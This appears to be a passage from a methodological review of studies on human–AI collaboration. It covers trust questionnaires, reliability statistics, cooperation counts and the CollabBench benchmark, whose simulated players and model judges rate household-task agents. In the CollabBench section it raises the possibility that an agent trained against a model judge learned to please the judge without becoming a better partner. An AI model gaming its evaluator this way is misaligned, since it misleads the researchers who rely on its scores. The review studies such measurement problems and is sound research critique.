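One of the other two conditions used the same software without goal inference, and the other used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each participant worked in all three conditions, in random order. They filled in the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human–robot interaction), which gives a score from 0 to 100, before the experiment and after each condition. The average score before the experiment was 68.6.

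| Condition | Average steps | Participants who finished | Trust afterwards | Change from 68.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 | +16.3 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 | +12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 | −11.5 |

The average of 10.2 steps for the reinforcement-learning policy combines one completed attempt with four abandoned ones. One person finished in nine steps, and the other four gave up in frustration after eight to fourteen. Because the average includes abandoned attempts, the policy would have had the best average in the table if those four had given up after two steps.

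The two language-model versions are closer. They differ by an average of 1.2 steps and 3.8 trust points. Across the panel, that is a total of six steps and 19 points, and one enthusiastic participant could account for the 19 points. The researchers call the gap in trust modest and report no statistical test. An exact signed-rank test could not have given a significant result at the 0.05 level, because its smallest possible p-value with five people is 2/32, or about 0.06. Goal inference also had little time to help, since the robot updated its estimate only twice in a typical run.

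Tests without people would have wrongly suggested that the reinforcement-learning policy was the better robot. Two copies of the policy completed all ten of their simulated runs in an average of five steps, while two language-model agents completed only six of ten. But when the policy worked with a language-model agent, the pair failed every time. The policy had learned to build with a partner trained alongside it, and neither people nor language models behave like that partner.

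### What the published scale adds

People's trust in the robot fell from 68.6 out of 100 before the experiment to 57.1 after they worked with it. Without the first rating, the later score could be read as mild trust. Zhang and colleagues did not take a baseline rating for the single trust question in the CoELA study, so it is unclear whether the silent version's 4.7 out of 7 was a gain or a loss. Even with a baseline, random order matters, because a participant's expectations in the second condition also reflect the first robot.

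Having several items also helps, but only if they suit the task. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists all 40 items in the scale. Participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, be dependable, function successfully or have errors. Some items were clearly meant for other settings, and someone stacking coloured blocks can only guess whether the robot will keep classified information secure or know friend from foe.

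At least five of the 40 items are about communication, including whether the robot will provide feedback and communicate with people, so a robot can get a higher trust score simply by talking. This matters for the pilot because the reinforcement-learning policy received no speech as input. At least three items on the 14-item short form are also about communication. If a talking robot scored 90 on those three and a silent one scored 0, those items alone would make their overall scores differ by 3 × 90 / 14 ≈ 19 points. The comparison between the two language-model versions avoids this problem because both could talk.

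The researchers do not report which form they used. The scale is also less well tested than its length suggests. The HRI Scale Database rates its development at 31% because it meets only four of 13 guidelines. Schaefer's 2016 paper, which introduced the scale, contains no definition of trust, no analysis of how the items group together and no reliability figure. The database gives other robot trust questionnaires higher ratings, including 85% for one about industrial robots.

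The best-known alternative is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Kohn and colleagues found that it was the most used questionnaire among those with a cited source.

| | Trust Perception Scale-HRI | Trust in Automation Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 40, or 14 in the short form | 12 |
| Answers | 0% to 100% of the time | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Subject | What the robot will be like and do | The system's qualities and the person's own confidence or suspicion |
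| Typical items | "Function successfully", "Malfunction" | "The system is reliable", "I am wary of the system" |
| Items to flip | Several, such as "Have errors" | Five |

The Trust in Automation Scale is closer to Lee and See's definition of trust because some of its items are about the person's attitude, whereas ratings given as percentages of the time are closer to a judgement of trustworthiness. The Trust in Automation Scale also fits a simulated character better because none of its items requires a physical robot, although a participant may wonder what it would mean for Bob to provide security.

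### How Cronbach's alpha works

The usual reliability figure for a multi-item scale is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items. The calculation compares how much people's answers to each item vary with how much their totals vary:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here *k* is the number of items, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1.

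Here are invented answers from five people to three items from the Trust in Automation Scale, with the answers about being wary already flipped:

| Participant | Confident | Reliable | Wary (flipped) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

Each item has a variance of 2, and the totals have a variance of 15.2:

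α = 3/2 × (1 − 6 / 15.2) ≈ 0.91

Researchers often treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough, so 0.91 is high. If they had forgotten to flip the third item, the totals would be 10, 14, 12, 13 and 16, with a variance of only 4:

α = 3/2 × (1 − 6 / 4) = −0.75

A negative alpha is a clear sign that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues could not have run this check on their single trust question because alpha needs at least two items.

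A high alpha does not prove that a scale's items measure a single thing. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the Trust in Automation Scale on people who had read short descriptions of AI systems. Alpha was 0.94, yet the items formed two groups, one about trust and one about distrust. Trust and distrust could be separate attitudes, or people may answer reversed items differently.

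A high alpha shows that people answered a scale's items consistently, but it doesn't prove that the items measure trust. Frederiksen's combined score for trust and competence had an alpha of 0.93, which doesn't show which of the two people had in mind. Three rewordings of "I enjoyed working with Bob" would probably have an equally high alpha, even though they measure enjoyment.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If all items have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of only 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and forty give 0.94. Alpha describes one set of answers, so an estimate from five people would be very uncertain. The pilot's researchers report no alpha, but it would have been of little use with so small a panel.

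### The case for a single question

Long questionnaires interrupt the work. Liu and colleagues had each participant play 12 trials, for 12 minutes in total. Filling in the 40-item scale after every trial would have meant 480 answers per person, compared with 144 for the 12-item scale and 12 for a single question. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers often repeat single questions during a task because they are so short, which helps show how ratings change over time.

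A single question can also measure much of what a longer scale does. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, answers to "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the total score on the Trust in Automation Scale. Participants answered all the items together about a system they had only read about, so the match may be weaker for people who are in the middle of a household task. Repeating the question averages out careless answers, but it doesn't correct for someone who misreads the scale the same way every time.

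As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues offer a three-item version of the scale that covers confidence, reliability and trust. It had an alpha of 0.97 and clearly separated descriptions of a well-performing AI assistant and a poor one, which participants rated 5.22 and 2.66 out of 7 on average. Other participants read the same descriptions and gave average ratings of 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. Answering three items after each of 12 trials would take 36 answers, few enough for a study in C-WAH.

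None of these questionnaires measures reliance. Kohn and colleagues list behaviour that researchers can record instead, such as how often people check an agent's work or take over from it. In C-WAH, researchers could count how often a participant searches a room that Bob has just reported empty. The count would need careful interpretation, because people also rely on an agent less when they are confident in their own ability. But it would take none of the participants' time and would avoid errors from misreading a rating scale.

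## Three studies in which ratings, scores and good cooperation come apart

Counting how often people check an agent's work shows how much they rely on it, but not whether they are right to. The human studies of CoELA, CoTS, REVECA and PCE did not measure whether reliance was justified. They also report no ratings from a later day and no count of how often one partner built on the other's work. Studies of a puzzle, a flying task and a cooking game each measured one of these things, and in each study a rating or score was a misleading measure of how well the partners worked together.

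### Judging the moves of an unseen partner

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 people judged whether an AI had picked the right puzzle pieces. A person, called the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes them in a text chat. The Worker, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sees 24 pieces but not the target, and places the ones that seem to match. Many pieces look alike. For example, a Helper who asks for the pink spiral could mean either of two pieces, one turning clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

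Participants read recorded exchanges from an earlier experiment in which 40 people played the game live with GPT-4.1. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes that experiment. For each placement, a participant took the Helper's point of view and estimated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece, then decided whether to carry on, have the Worker undo the move, ask it to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. The Worker was right only about 36% of the time in these exchanges, so a careful Helper would have stepped in often.

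The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, with 41 to 43 people in each. The placements were the same in all five. Only the information about them changed:

| Condition | What the participant had to go on |
|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message, which was often vague |
| Described | The original message and a precise description of the piece |
| Hedged | The same as Described, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong placements |
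| Visible board | The original message and a view of the Worker's board |
| Self-hedged | The same as Described, with doubt added whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high |

To measure the quality of people's decisions, the researchers calculated how much more often each participant accepted correct placements than wrong ones:

action discrimination = % of correct placements accepted − % of wrong placements accepted

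A perfect judge would score 100, and someone who accepted everything or rejected everything would score 0. This measure is better than counting good decisions because the Worker was wrong 64% of the time, so a participant could make the right decision 64% of the time by rejecting every placement without reading anything.

### The smoothest condition had the worst decisions

After judging the placements, participants rated from 1 to 5 how smooth the interaction was and how well the AI had understood the Helper.

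| Condition | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Action discrimination | Smoothness | AI understood the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 3.38 | 3.60 |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.24 |

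People in the Generic condition accepted nearly four in five placements, whether the placements were right or wrong. Only about 42% of their decisions were correct (0.36 × 79.0 + 0.64 × 21.7), compared with the 64% they would have achieved by rejecting everything. Yet they gave the interaction the highest rating for smoothness. Smoothness ratings were lowest in the Hedged and Visible board conditions, where people made the best decisions.

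GPT-4.1 picked the same pieces in every condition, so it understood the Helper equally well in all of them. But participants' average rating of its understanding ranged from 3.24 to 4.08, depending on what they could find out about its mistakes. The communication question in the CoELA study also asked whether Bob understood the participant's messages. A high rating could mean that he did, or that the participant never discovered that he hadn't.

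A rough interaction doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Self-hedged felt about as rough as Hedged, but its discrimination was only 10 points. In the Hedged condition, the researchers used the correct answers to add doubt only to wrong placements, which a real agent couldn't do. Self-hedged relied on GPT-4.1's own estimate of its uncertainty, and 29 of the 42 placements it flagged were wrong (69%, compared with about 64% if it had flagged placements at random). People accepted correct placements 49% of the time when Self-hedged flagged them, compared with 87% for the same placements in the Described condition. That comparison rests on only 13 placements, but it suggests that an agent that expresses doubt about correct decisions can lead people to reject them.

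The low smoothness ratings may have been fair. The people in the original recordings could not see the board, so they often carried on as if a wrong piece were right. A participant who could see the board watched a pair get further from the target while neither of them noticed, and she was probably right to rate that exchange as less smooth.

### How close the puzzle is to a household task

In both the puzzle and C-WAH, the partner works out of sight, each side has information the other lacks, and a person has to judge from short text messages whether the work is going well. The Worker's message that it has placed the spiral is like Bob's message that he has searched the bedroom.

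C-WAH and the puzzle study involve different kinds of mistake, though. In C-WAH any two cupcakes count, so Bob is unlikely to bring the wrong one. He is more likely to report that a room is empty after leaving a cabinet unopened. A participant who believes him may then spend 20 steps searching elsewhere, whereas in the puzzle study nothing happened after a decision, and asking the Worker to check took no time. People might be more reluctant to ask if each question delayed them by a step.

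The live experiment suggests that the basic problem also occurs in live interaction, not only when people read recordings. Poelitz and colleagues found that pairs matched the target pattern more often when the Helper could see the board. Human Helpers without this view made significantly fewer corrections, although the researchers had expected them to compensate by correcting and questioning more. Accuracy did not improve over four puzzles, even though the same pieces recurred. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only ten people in each combination of role and view and used one model, which is now old.

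### A person presented as an AI

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One pilot steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each had a different view. A run had up to 15 rings, which became smaller along the way, and it ended early if the team hit or missed one. In some runs the pilots could talk freely, in some they could use only command words such as "faster", and in others they had to stay silent.

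Ten teams had three participants each. In another twelve, two participants flew with Alice, who controlled the speed. An introductory video presented Alice as an advanced AI, but she was an experimenter with an electronically altered voice. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study.

Every team attended three sessions, at least 24 hours apart. After each session, participants rated how helpful each teammate was and how much each acted as a leader. The scale had only three points: "not at all", "a little" and "very well".

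After the first session, participants rated Alice lower on helpfulness (p = 0.038) and leadership (p = 0.0085) than the human-only teams rated their speed pilot. By the third session, the differences were negligible. Trust in Alice rose from each session to the next.

The human-only teams passed more rings than the teams with Alice in every session, and the published test results imply that their lead grew from about 0.7 standard deviations in the first session to 1.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The lead was significant in the second and third sessions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.001) but not in the first (p = 0.11). Over the three sessions, trust in Alice rose and people's opinion of Alice caught up with their opinion of a human pilot, but the teams with Alice fell further behind. Trust also changed without a matching change in performance in PCE, where removing messages lowered trust but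 had little effect on the number of steps.

The people flying with Alice also talked less than people in the human-only teams and pressed their controls far more often, although Alice pressed hers about as often as a human speed pilot did. Qin and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to make up for what they saw as her shortcomings.

### How firm the change in ratings is

The early gap in ratings is less certain than the two p-values suggest. The study compared two ratings in each of three sessions, making six comparisons. The paper mentions a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, but 0.038 and 0.0085 are uncorrected. Multiplying them by six for the correction would give 0.23 and 0.051, and neither would be significant.

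As with the PCE ratings, a significant result in one case but not in another does not prove that the two differ, and the paper reports a test of the change itself only for trust. The scale also has only three points, so if the human pilots' ratings were already close to "very well" after the first session, they had little room to rise, and any improvement in Alice's would narrow the gap. The paper reports trust only for Alice, so trust in a human pilot might have risen just as much.

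Even so, the rise in trust is a good reason not to rely too heavily on ratings from one session. The same trained experimenter played Alice every time, so her skill probably changed little between sessions, and most of the rise probably came from participants getting used to her. A C-WAH panel that works with an agent for a few trials in one afternoon may be rating its first impression. The panel could give an unfamiliar agent a 4 but raise it to a 6 after a week, or could overrate a charming agent at first because they hadn't yet noticed how often it forgot where objects were.

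### How much the AI label explains

It is tempting to conclude that people worked worse because they believed that Alice was an AI. She was a person and an expert at the task, after all. But the label was not the only difference between the two kinds of team:

- Alice used a monitor and keyboard, while the human speed pilots wore headsets and used hand controllers.
- The experimenter had to behave consistently with every team, so she may have adapted less to her partners than an ordinary participant would.
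- The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases instead of assigning people to them at random.
- They excluded 13 of the 23 human-only teams but only one of the 13 teams with Alice.

Five of those 13 excluded human-only teams dropped out when a member could not complete all three sessions, so the teams that did return may have been more committed or got on better. The other eight had technical problems, which are less likely to be related to skill, but losing more than half of the human-only teams still makes the comparison less reliable.

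*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) isolates the effect of the label by keeping the partner the same and changing only whether it is labelled "AI" or "human". Participants played a game in which each group member decides how much to contribute. Under both labels, they agreed that their teammates were fair, trustworthy and cooperative, but they tended to see the AI as a tool more than as a teammate. The game involved no physical coordination, so the label could still matter more when people have to steer together.

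People also guess which of their teammates are machines. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants correctly identified AI teammates only 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI in 27.6% of cases. These results make Alice's disguise plausible. But hiding the label does not remove its influence, because a participant who wrongly suspects that her partner is an AI may treat them like one.

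### Counting how teammates build on each other's actions

A team's score doesn't show whether its members worked together or just worked at the same time. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of the difference and tested it in the cooking game Overcooked.

They describe each action by its preconditions, which have to be true before a player can do it, and its effects, which become true afterwards. Putting an onion on a counter has the effect "onion on counter", and picking it up has the precondition "onion on counter". Two actions by different players are interdependent if one supplies what the other needs:

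add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ)

Here add(*a*ⱼ) is what the giver's action makes true, and pre(*a*ᵢ) is what the receiver's later action requires.

The researchers count an interdependence as constructive only if the object handed over ends up as part of the goal, such as an onion in a soup that the team serves. To exclude circular hand-overs, they also require that the giver does not get the object back in the same state and that the receiver has not held it in that state before.

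Suppose a participant and an agent make one soup, which takes three onions and a dish:

| What happens | Interdependent pairs | Constructive |
|---|---|---|
| The participant puts an onion on the counter, and the agent puts it in the pot | 1 | 1 |
| The participant puts down another onion. The agent picks it up and puts it back, so the participant carries it to the pot herself | 2 | 0 |
| The agent fetches the last onion and puts it in the pot | 0 | 0 |
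| The participant fetches a dish and serves the soup | 0 | 0 |
| The agent puts a spare dish on the counter, and the participant picks it up just before time runs out | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 |

The team served one soup with four interdependent pairs of actions, only one of which was constructive. If each player had fetched everything themselves, there would have been no interdependent pairs, but the score would have been the same.

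### Good scores with few useful hand-overs

The researchers paired people with four agents called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. The agents had learned the game through reinforcement learning, by playing with many simulated partners, and none of them used a language model. After a pilot with five people, 31 students each played 16 rounds in the main study.

Participants played in two kitchens. In one, the players stood on opposite sides of a counter and had to pass ingredients across it, so neither could make soup alone. In the other, either player could make soup alone, so cooperation was optional.

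| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive pairs | Score, cooperation required | Constructive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams with COLE had the highest average score in the table but fewer than two constructive pairs of actions per round. In the kitchen that required cooperation, they scored lower but had six times as many constructive pairs. Across teams, scores and constructive pairs correlated strongly when cooperation was required (0.81) and only weakly when it was optional (0.19).

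The strong correlation arises partly because every onion in that kitchen has to cross the counter, so a team cannot serve more soup without more hand-overs. The weak correlation is more useful because it shows that the score is a poor measure of cooperation when each player can manage alone. C-WAH resembles the kitchen with the weak correlation, since a single character can finish any of its tasks, only more slowly.

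People did seem to offer the agents help. When a participant put something on the counter in the optional kitchen, the agents failed to use it 70% to 98% of the time, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. Some of these may not have been offers, because someone might put down an onion just to free her hands. The researchers also ran a test that removes this doubt, pairing the agents with a program that followed a fixed plan of passing onions across the counter. COLE ignored 89% of the program's hand-overs and MEP ignored 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored nothing.

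Participants noticed only some of this. After each round, they answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the extended version of the paper reports their answers (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025). In the optional kitchen, they gave their partners an average of 3.33 for responding to their attempts to work together and 3.31 for making such attempts. Both averages are slightly but significantly above the neutral 3, although the agents had ignored most of what people put on the counter. But the tests treated 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent, so this evidence is weaker than the tests suggest. Still, people rated their partners as more responsive in the kitchen where the agents took more of what people offered, so the ratings reflected some of the agents' behavior.

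Partners can cooperate well and still have a low count of constructive pairs. For example, two people who split up to search different rooms may never hand each other anything, so they would score zero. The count is most informative alongside a record of ignored offers, which shows whether one partner tried to cooperate while the other didn't.

### Adding these measures to a household study

Researchers could collect all of this in C-WAH with few changes. To measure decision quality, they could check Bob's reports against the simulator's record of where everything is. Suppose he reports that ten rooms are empty over several trials, but two of them contain a fork he missed. If a participant skips six of the eight rooms that are empty and one of the other two, her discrimination is 75% − 50% = 25 points. Wrong reports may be rare with a good agent, so the researchers might have to deliberately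 make Bob overlook things.

Repeated sessions can use the existing equipment but require participants who are willing to return. Researchers should have the same people rate the same agents each time and record the steps taken, so that they can compare growing trust with actual progress.

The interdependence measure would have to include information, because partners in C-WAH help each other more by reporting where objects are than by handing them over. Biswas and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined search-and-rescue task in which a firefighter finds a victim, which allows a nurse to go and treat the victim. Similarly, Bob's report of a plate in the bedroom would count as constructive if the participant then fetched the plate and put it on the table.

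Here is how two agents might compare, with invented results:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 60 | 62 |
| Trust after the first session (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Trust after the third session (out of 7) | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Correct reports that people relied on | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong reports that people relied on | 80% | 35% |
| Constructive reports and hand-overs per trial | 0.6 | 2.8 |

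Agent A would look better in a study that recorded only steps and first-session trust. The other rows suggest that people believe Agent A whether it is right or wrong, make little use of what it does, and trust it less as they get to know it.

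## CollabBench replaces people with simulated partners and model judges

Repeated sessions and extra measures make a human study slower and more expensive. Some researchers avoid much of this time and expense by having a language model play the person, and sometimes by having one give the ratings too. *CollabBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does both in a modified version of C-WAH. It also tests a few agents with real people, which provides a partial check on the simulation.

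### Why researchers simulate people

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator for people and robots in homes, lists four problems with testing physical robots on real people: safety, cost, small scale and the difficulty of standardising the tests. Safety matters little in C-WAH, where nobody can get hurt, but the other three problems still matter.

CollabBench runs 150 trials to test one agent in one of the two roles, with 15 simulated players for each of ten tasks. Running that many trials with human participants would take 15 people per agent if each person did ten, as in the CoELA study. Each agent also meets the same simulated players, so no agent benefits from having more patient partners. Researchers can choose how these players differ, whereas twelve volunteers from a university may all be young, cooperative and used to computer games.

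The program that played Alice in *Watch-And-Help* had some of these advantages, but it lacked a personality and the ability to talk, both of which language models can provide.

### How CollabBench builds its players

The players are based on characters with a low, medium or high level of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Three language models played these characters, and software grouped similar stretches of play. A language model summarised each group in a sentence or two, and these summaries became the player profiles.

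To filter the profiles, the researchers had a language model act out each one in three games. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, deducted points when the player's reasoning did not fit its personality or its actions did not fit its reasoning. The researchers kept up to 30 of the best profiles for each task, and experts checked them. The profiles for C-WAH fall into five broad types:

| Player type | Typical behaviour |
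|---|---|
| Efficient Collaborator | Divides the work fairly and reports progress |
| Proactive Leader | Starts conversations and delegates tasks |
| Independent Loner | Works alone and says little |
| Hesitant Laggard | Moves slowly and repeats simple actions for fear of mistakes |
| Anxious Doubter | Rechecks finished work and keeps asking for confirmation |

Teams did better with players who communicated and divided up the work, and worse with hesitant or uncommunicative ones. CollabBench presents this as evidence of realism because it matches intuition. But a model told to hesitate will naturally be slow, so the result mainly confirms that the model follows its profile. The filter has the same weakness, since it tests whether a character is consistent, not whether real people behave that way.

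Researchers can check simulated people against real ones. *PACT* (2026), a study of a household robot with ten simulated humans, uses a method that others had validated partly by comparing the characters' intentions with those of real people over several days. This comparison is a stronger check, although researchers can learn little from a person's daily routine about how she reacts when a partner interrupts her.

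In CollabBench's main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 plays every character. Its prompt contains three instructions to do what its partner says if it has no clear plan of its own. It must also send a message when it finds a goal object, completes a sub-goal or needs help. Even the Independent Loner receives these rules, so it is probably more obedient and talkative than a real loner.

### How the model judge calculates a score

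DeepSeek-V3.1 also rates the agents. It reads each run in groups of three decisions, including the agent's private reasoning, its messages and its actions. For each group, it starts from 5 points and deducts one to three points per fault, with separate scores for three qualities:

- **Helpfulness:** faults include unclear messages, duplicated work and getting stuck.
- **Trustfulness:** faults include ignoring requests and reporting discoveries late.
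- **Empathy:** faults include a cold tone and failing to reassure an uncertain player.

The score for the whole run is:

score = 5 − 0.8 × *v* − 0.8 × *g* − *p*

Here *v* is the average number of faults per group, *g* is the most points lost in any one group, and *p* is a penalty for sending too few messages. Suppose a run has ten groups and five faults, and the worst group loses 2 points. Without a penalty, the score is 5 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 3.

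The penalty applies when messages make up less than 15% of the agent's decisions and reaches 2 points if the agent is silent. A silent agent can therefore score at most 3 for helpfulness, even if it finds and delivers most of the objects. In the PCE study, people trusted the silent agent significantly less but did not rate it significantly less useful, so the study did not establish the loss of helpfulness built into CollabBench's formula.

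The judge also sees the agent's reasoning, which a participant would not. An agent can therefore lose points for inconsiderate reasoning, or avoid a deduction because its reasoning shows that it understood what its partner wanted.

### Training an agent to please the judge

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to be a better partner. One version received a reward only for finishing quickly. The full version also received rewards for sending messages and for good collaboration, as scored by a model judge. These are the results for one of the two roles in C-WAH:

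| Model controlling the agent | Steps | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5 | 2.66 | 3.74 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.3 | 2.32 | 3.35 | 2.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 84.5 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for speed only | 58.4 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full training | 71.6 | 1.43 | 3.03 | 3.33 |

The version trained only for speed was the fastest in the table, but it gradually stopped communicating and worked as if it had no partner. The full version took 13 more steps but scored higher on all three qualities.

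DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partner, judged the runs and was one of the models tested. It scored GPT-5.2 higher than itself, so it showed no obvious favouritism. A bigger concern is that the full version was trained to show much the same qualities that the judge later scored. The full version's higher scores could mean that it had become a better partner or that it had learned to produce what model judges score highly.

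### Fifteen people try the trained agent

The user study helps to separate these explanations. Fifteen people (twelve men and three women, average age 21.8) each did one of three tasks with all three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. After working with each version, they answered five questions on a five-point scale:

| Quality | Main question | What the follow-up asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "Did Bob's actions align with your shared goals?" | Understanding the plan and acting logically |
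| Helpfulness | "Was Bob's communication clear and useful?" | Giving information the person could act on |
| Trustfulness | "Did Bob follow your instructions or respond to requests?" | Listening and acting accordingly |
| Trustfulness | "Did Bob keep you updated (e.g., when changing rooms)?" | Sharing his status in time |
| Empathy | "Did Bob seem supportive and collaborative?" | Encouragement, politeness or awareness of the team |

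The two trustfulness questions are about obedience and updates, which might lead to trust, but none of the questions asks whether the participant trusted Bob. A participant could give Bob a 5 on both trustfulness questions and still distrust him enough to recheck every room he had searched.

Participants gave the full version substantially higher ratings on all three qualities. They described the version trained for speed as efficient but cold. This is good evidence that the full version had learned something people notice, and not only how to score well with a model judge.

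Both trained versions took significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. The researchers conclude that rewarding good collaboration did not seriously reduce efficiency, although it added 13 steps with simulated partners. The human study may have been too small to detect a difference of that size, or people may have made better use of the extra messages.

The study compared three versions of one small model. It therefore cannot confirm the benchmark's ranking of different models, such as GPT-5.2 above DeepSeek-V3.1.

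### Spearman correlation and the judge's agreement with people

The researchers also compared model judges with human raters on runs covering five player types and five tasks. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if high scores in one set don't tend to go with high or low scores in the other, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

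Here are invented scores for five runs:

| Run | Judge's score | Judge's rank | People's score | People's rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 2 | 3.9 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3.0 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 3.6 | 5 | 4.7 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

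The squared differences add up to 2, and *n* is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation is high even though people's scores are one to two points above the judge's, because ρ depends only on the order of the scores.

The real correlations depended on the judge:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
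| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings agreed fairly well with people's on all three qualities. If the comparison used one run for each pairing of player type and task, it covered 25 runs, and a correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

This supports using the judge to sort runs from worse to better, but some of the agreement may come from easy cases. If runs with an Anxious Doubter go badly and runs with a Proactive Leader go well, both the judge and the human raters will score the first group lower. The correlation could then be high even if the judge were poor at comparing two good agents working with the same player.

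The players in these runs were simulated, so the human raters, like the model judges, were rating interactions they had not taken part in. Reading a message in a transcript is very different from stopping halfway to a cabinet to answer it. A model judge could rank agents in the same order as people do and still miss that the top-ranked agent is tiring to work with, or that people would rather do the chore alone.

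### Simulated people are easier to work with

The largest comparison of real and simulated people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when a model did.

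The simulated customers tended to be more polite than people and to give more information at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's. In C-WAH, a participant might similarly write "kitchen?" where a simulated player would explain where it was, what it was holding and where it planned to go.

Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each model resembled people in its behaviour and ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1, which plays CollabBench's characters, scored 76.0 out of 100, the highest of any model. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Making a simulator more human is difficult. A prompt based on the researchers' findings made some of GPT-5 mini's behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

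Researchers can't correct for an easy simulated partner by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies with the task and the model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Agents' success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

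### When the robot finishes first

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control both a robot and a simulated human in 1,000 household tasks. The two could not send messages, but in some conditions they could see what their partner was doing or share what they knew about objects whenever they were in the same room.

The researchers also tested whether agents did better when each predicted its partner's next action before choosing its own. Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. It also lowered the success rate in all four further combinations, where both agents knew where everything was.

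One possible reason is that an agent skips a job because it wrongly expects its partner to do it. Even the two models tested with complete information about the home mispredicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time. The instruction also made the prompt longer, which may have contributed. Agents that can talk can try to avoid such mistakes by asking their partner, as REVECA does when it suspects that an object is gone.

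Most studies in C-WAH report one step count for the whole team. Szlatincsán and colleagues measured each character's work separately, using two figures:

- the share of sub-tasks that the robot completed
- the share of each character's planning decisions that came after its partner had finished

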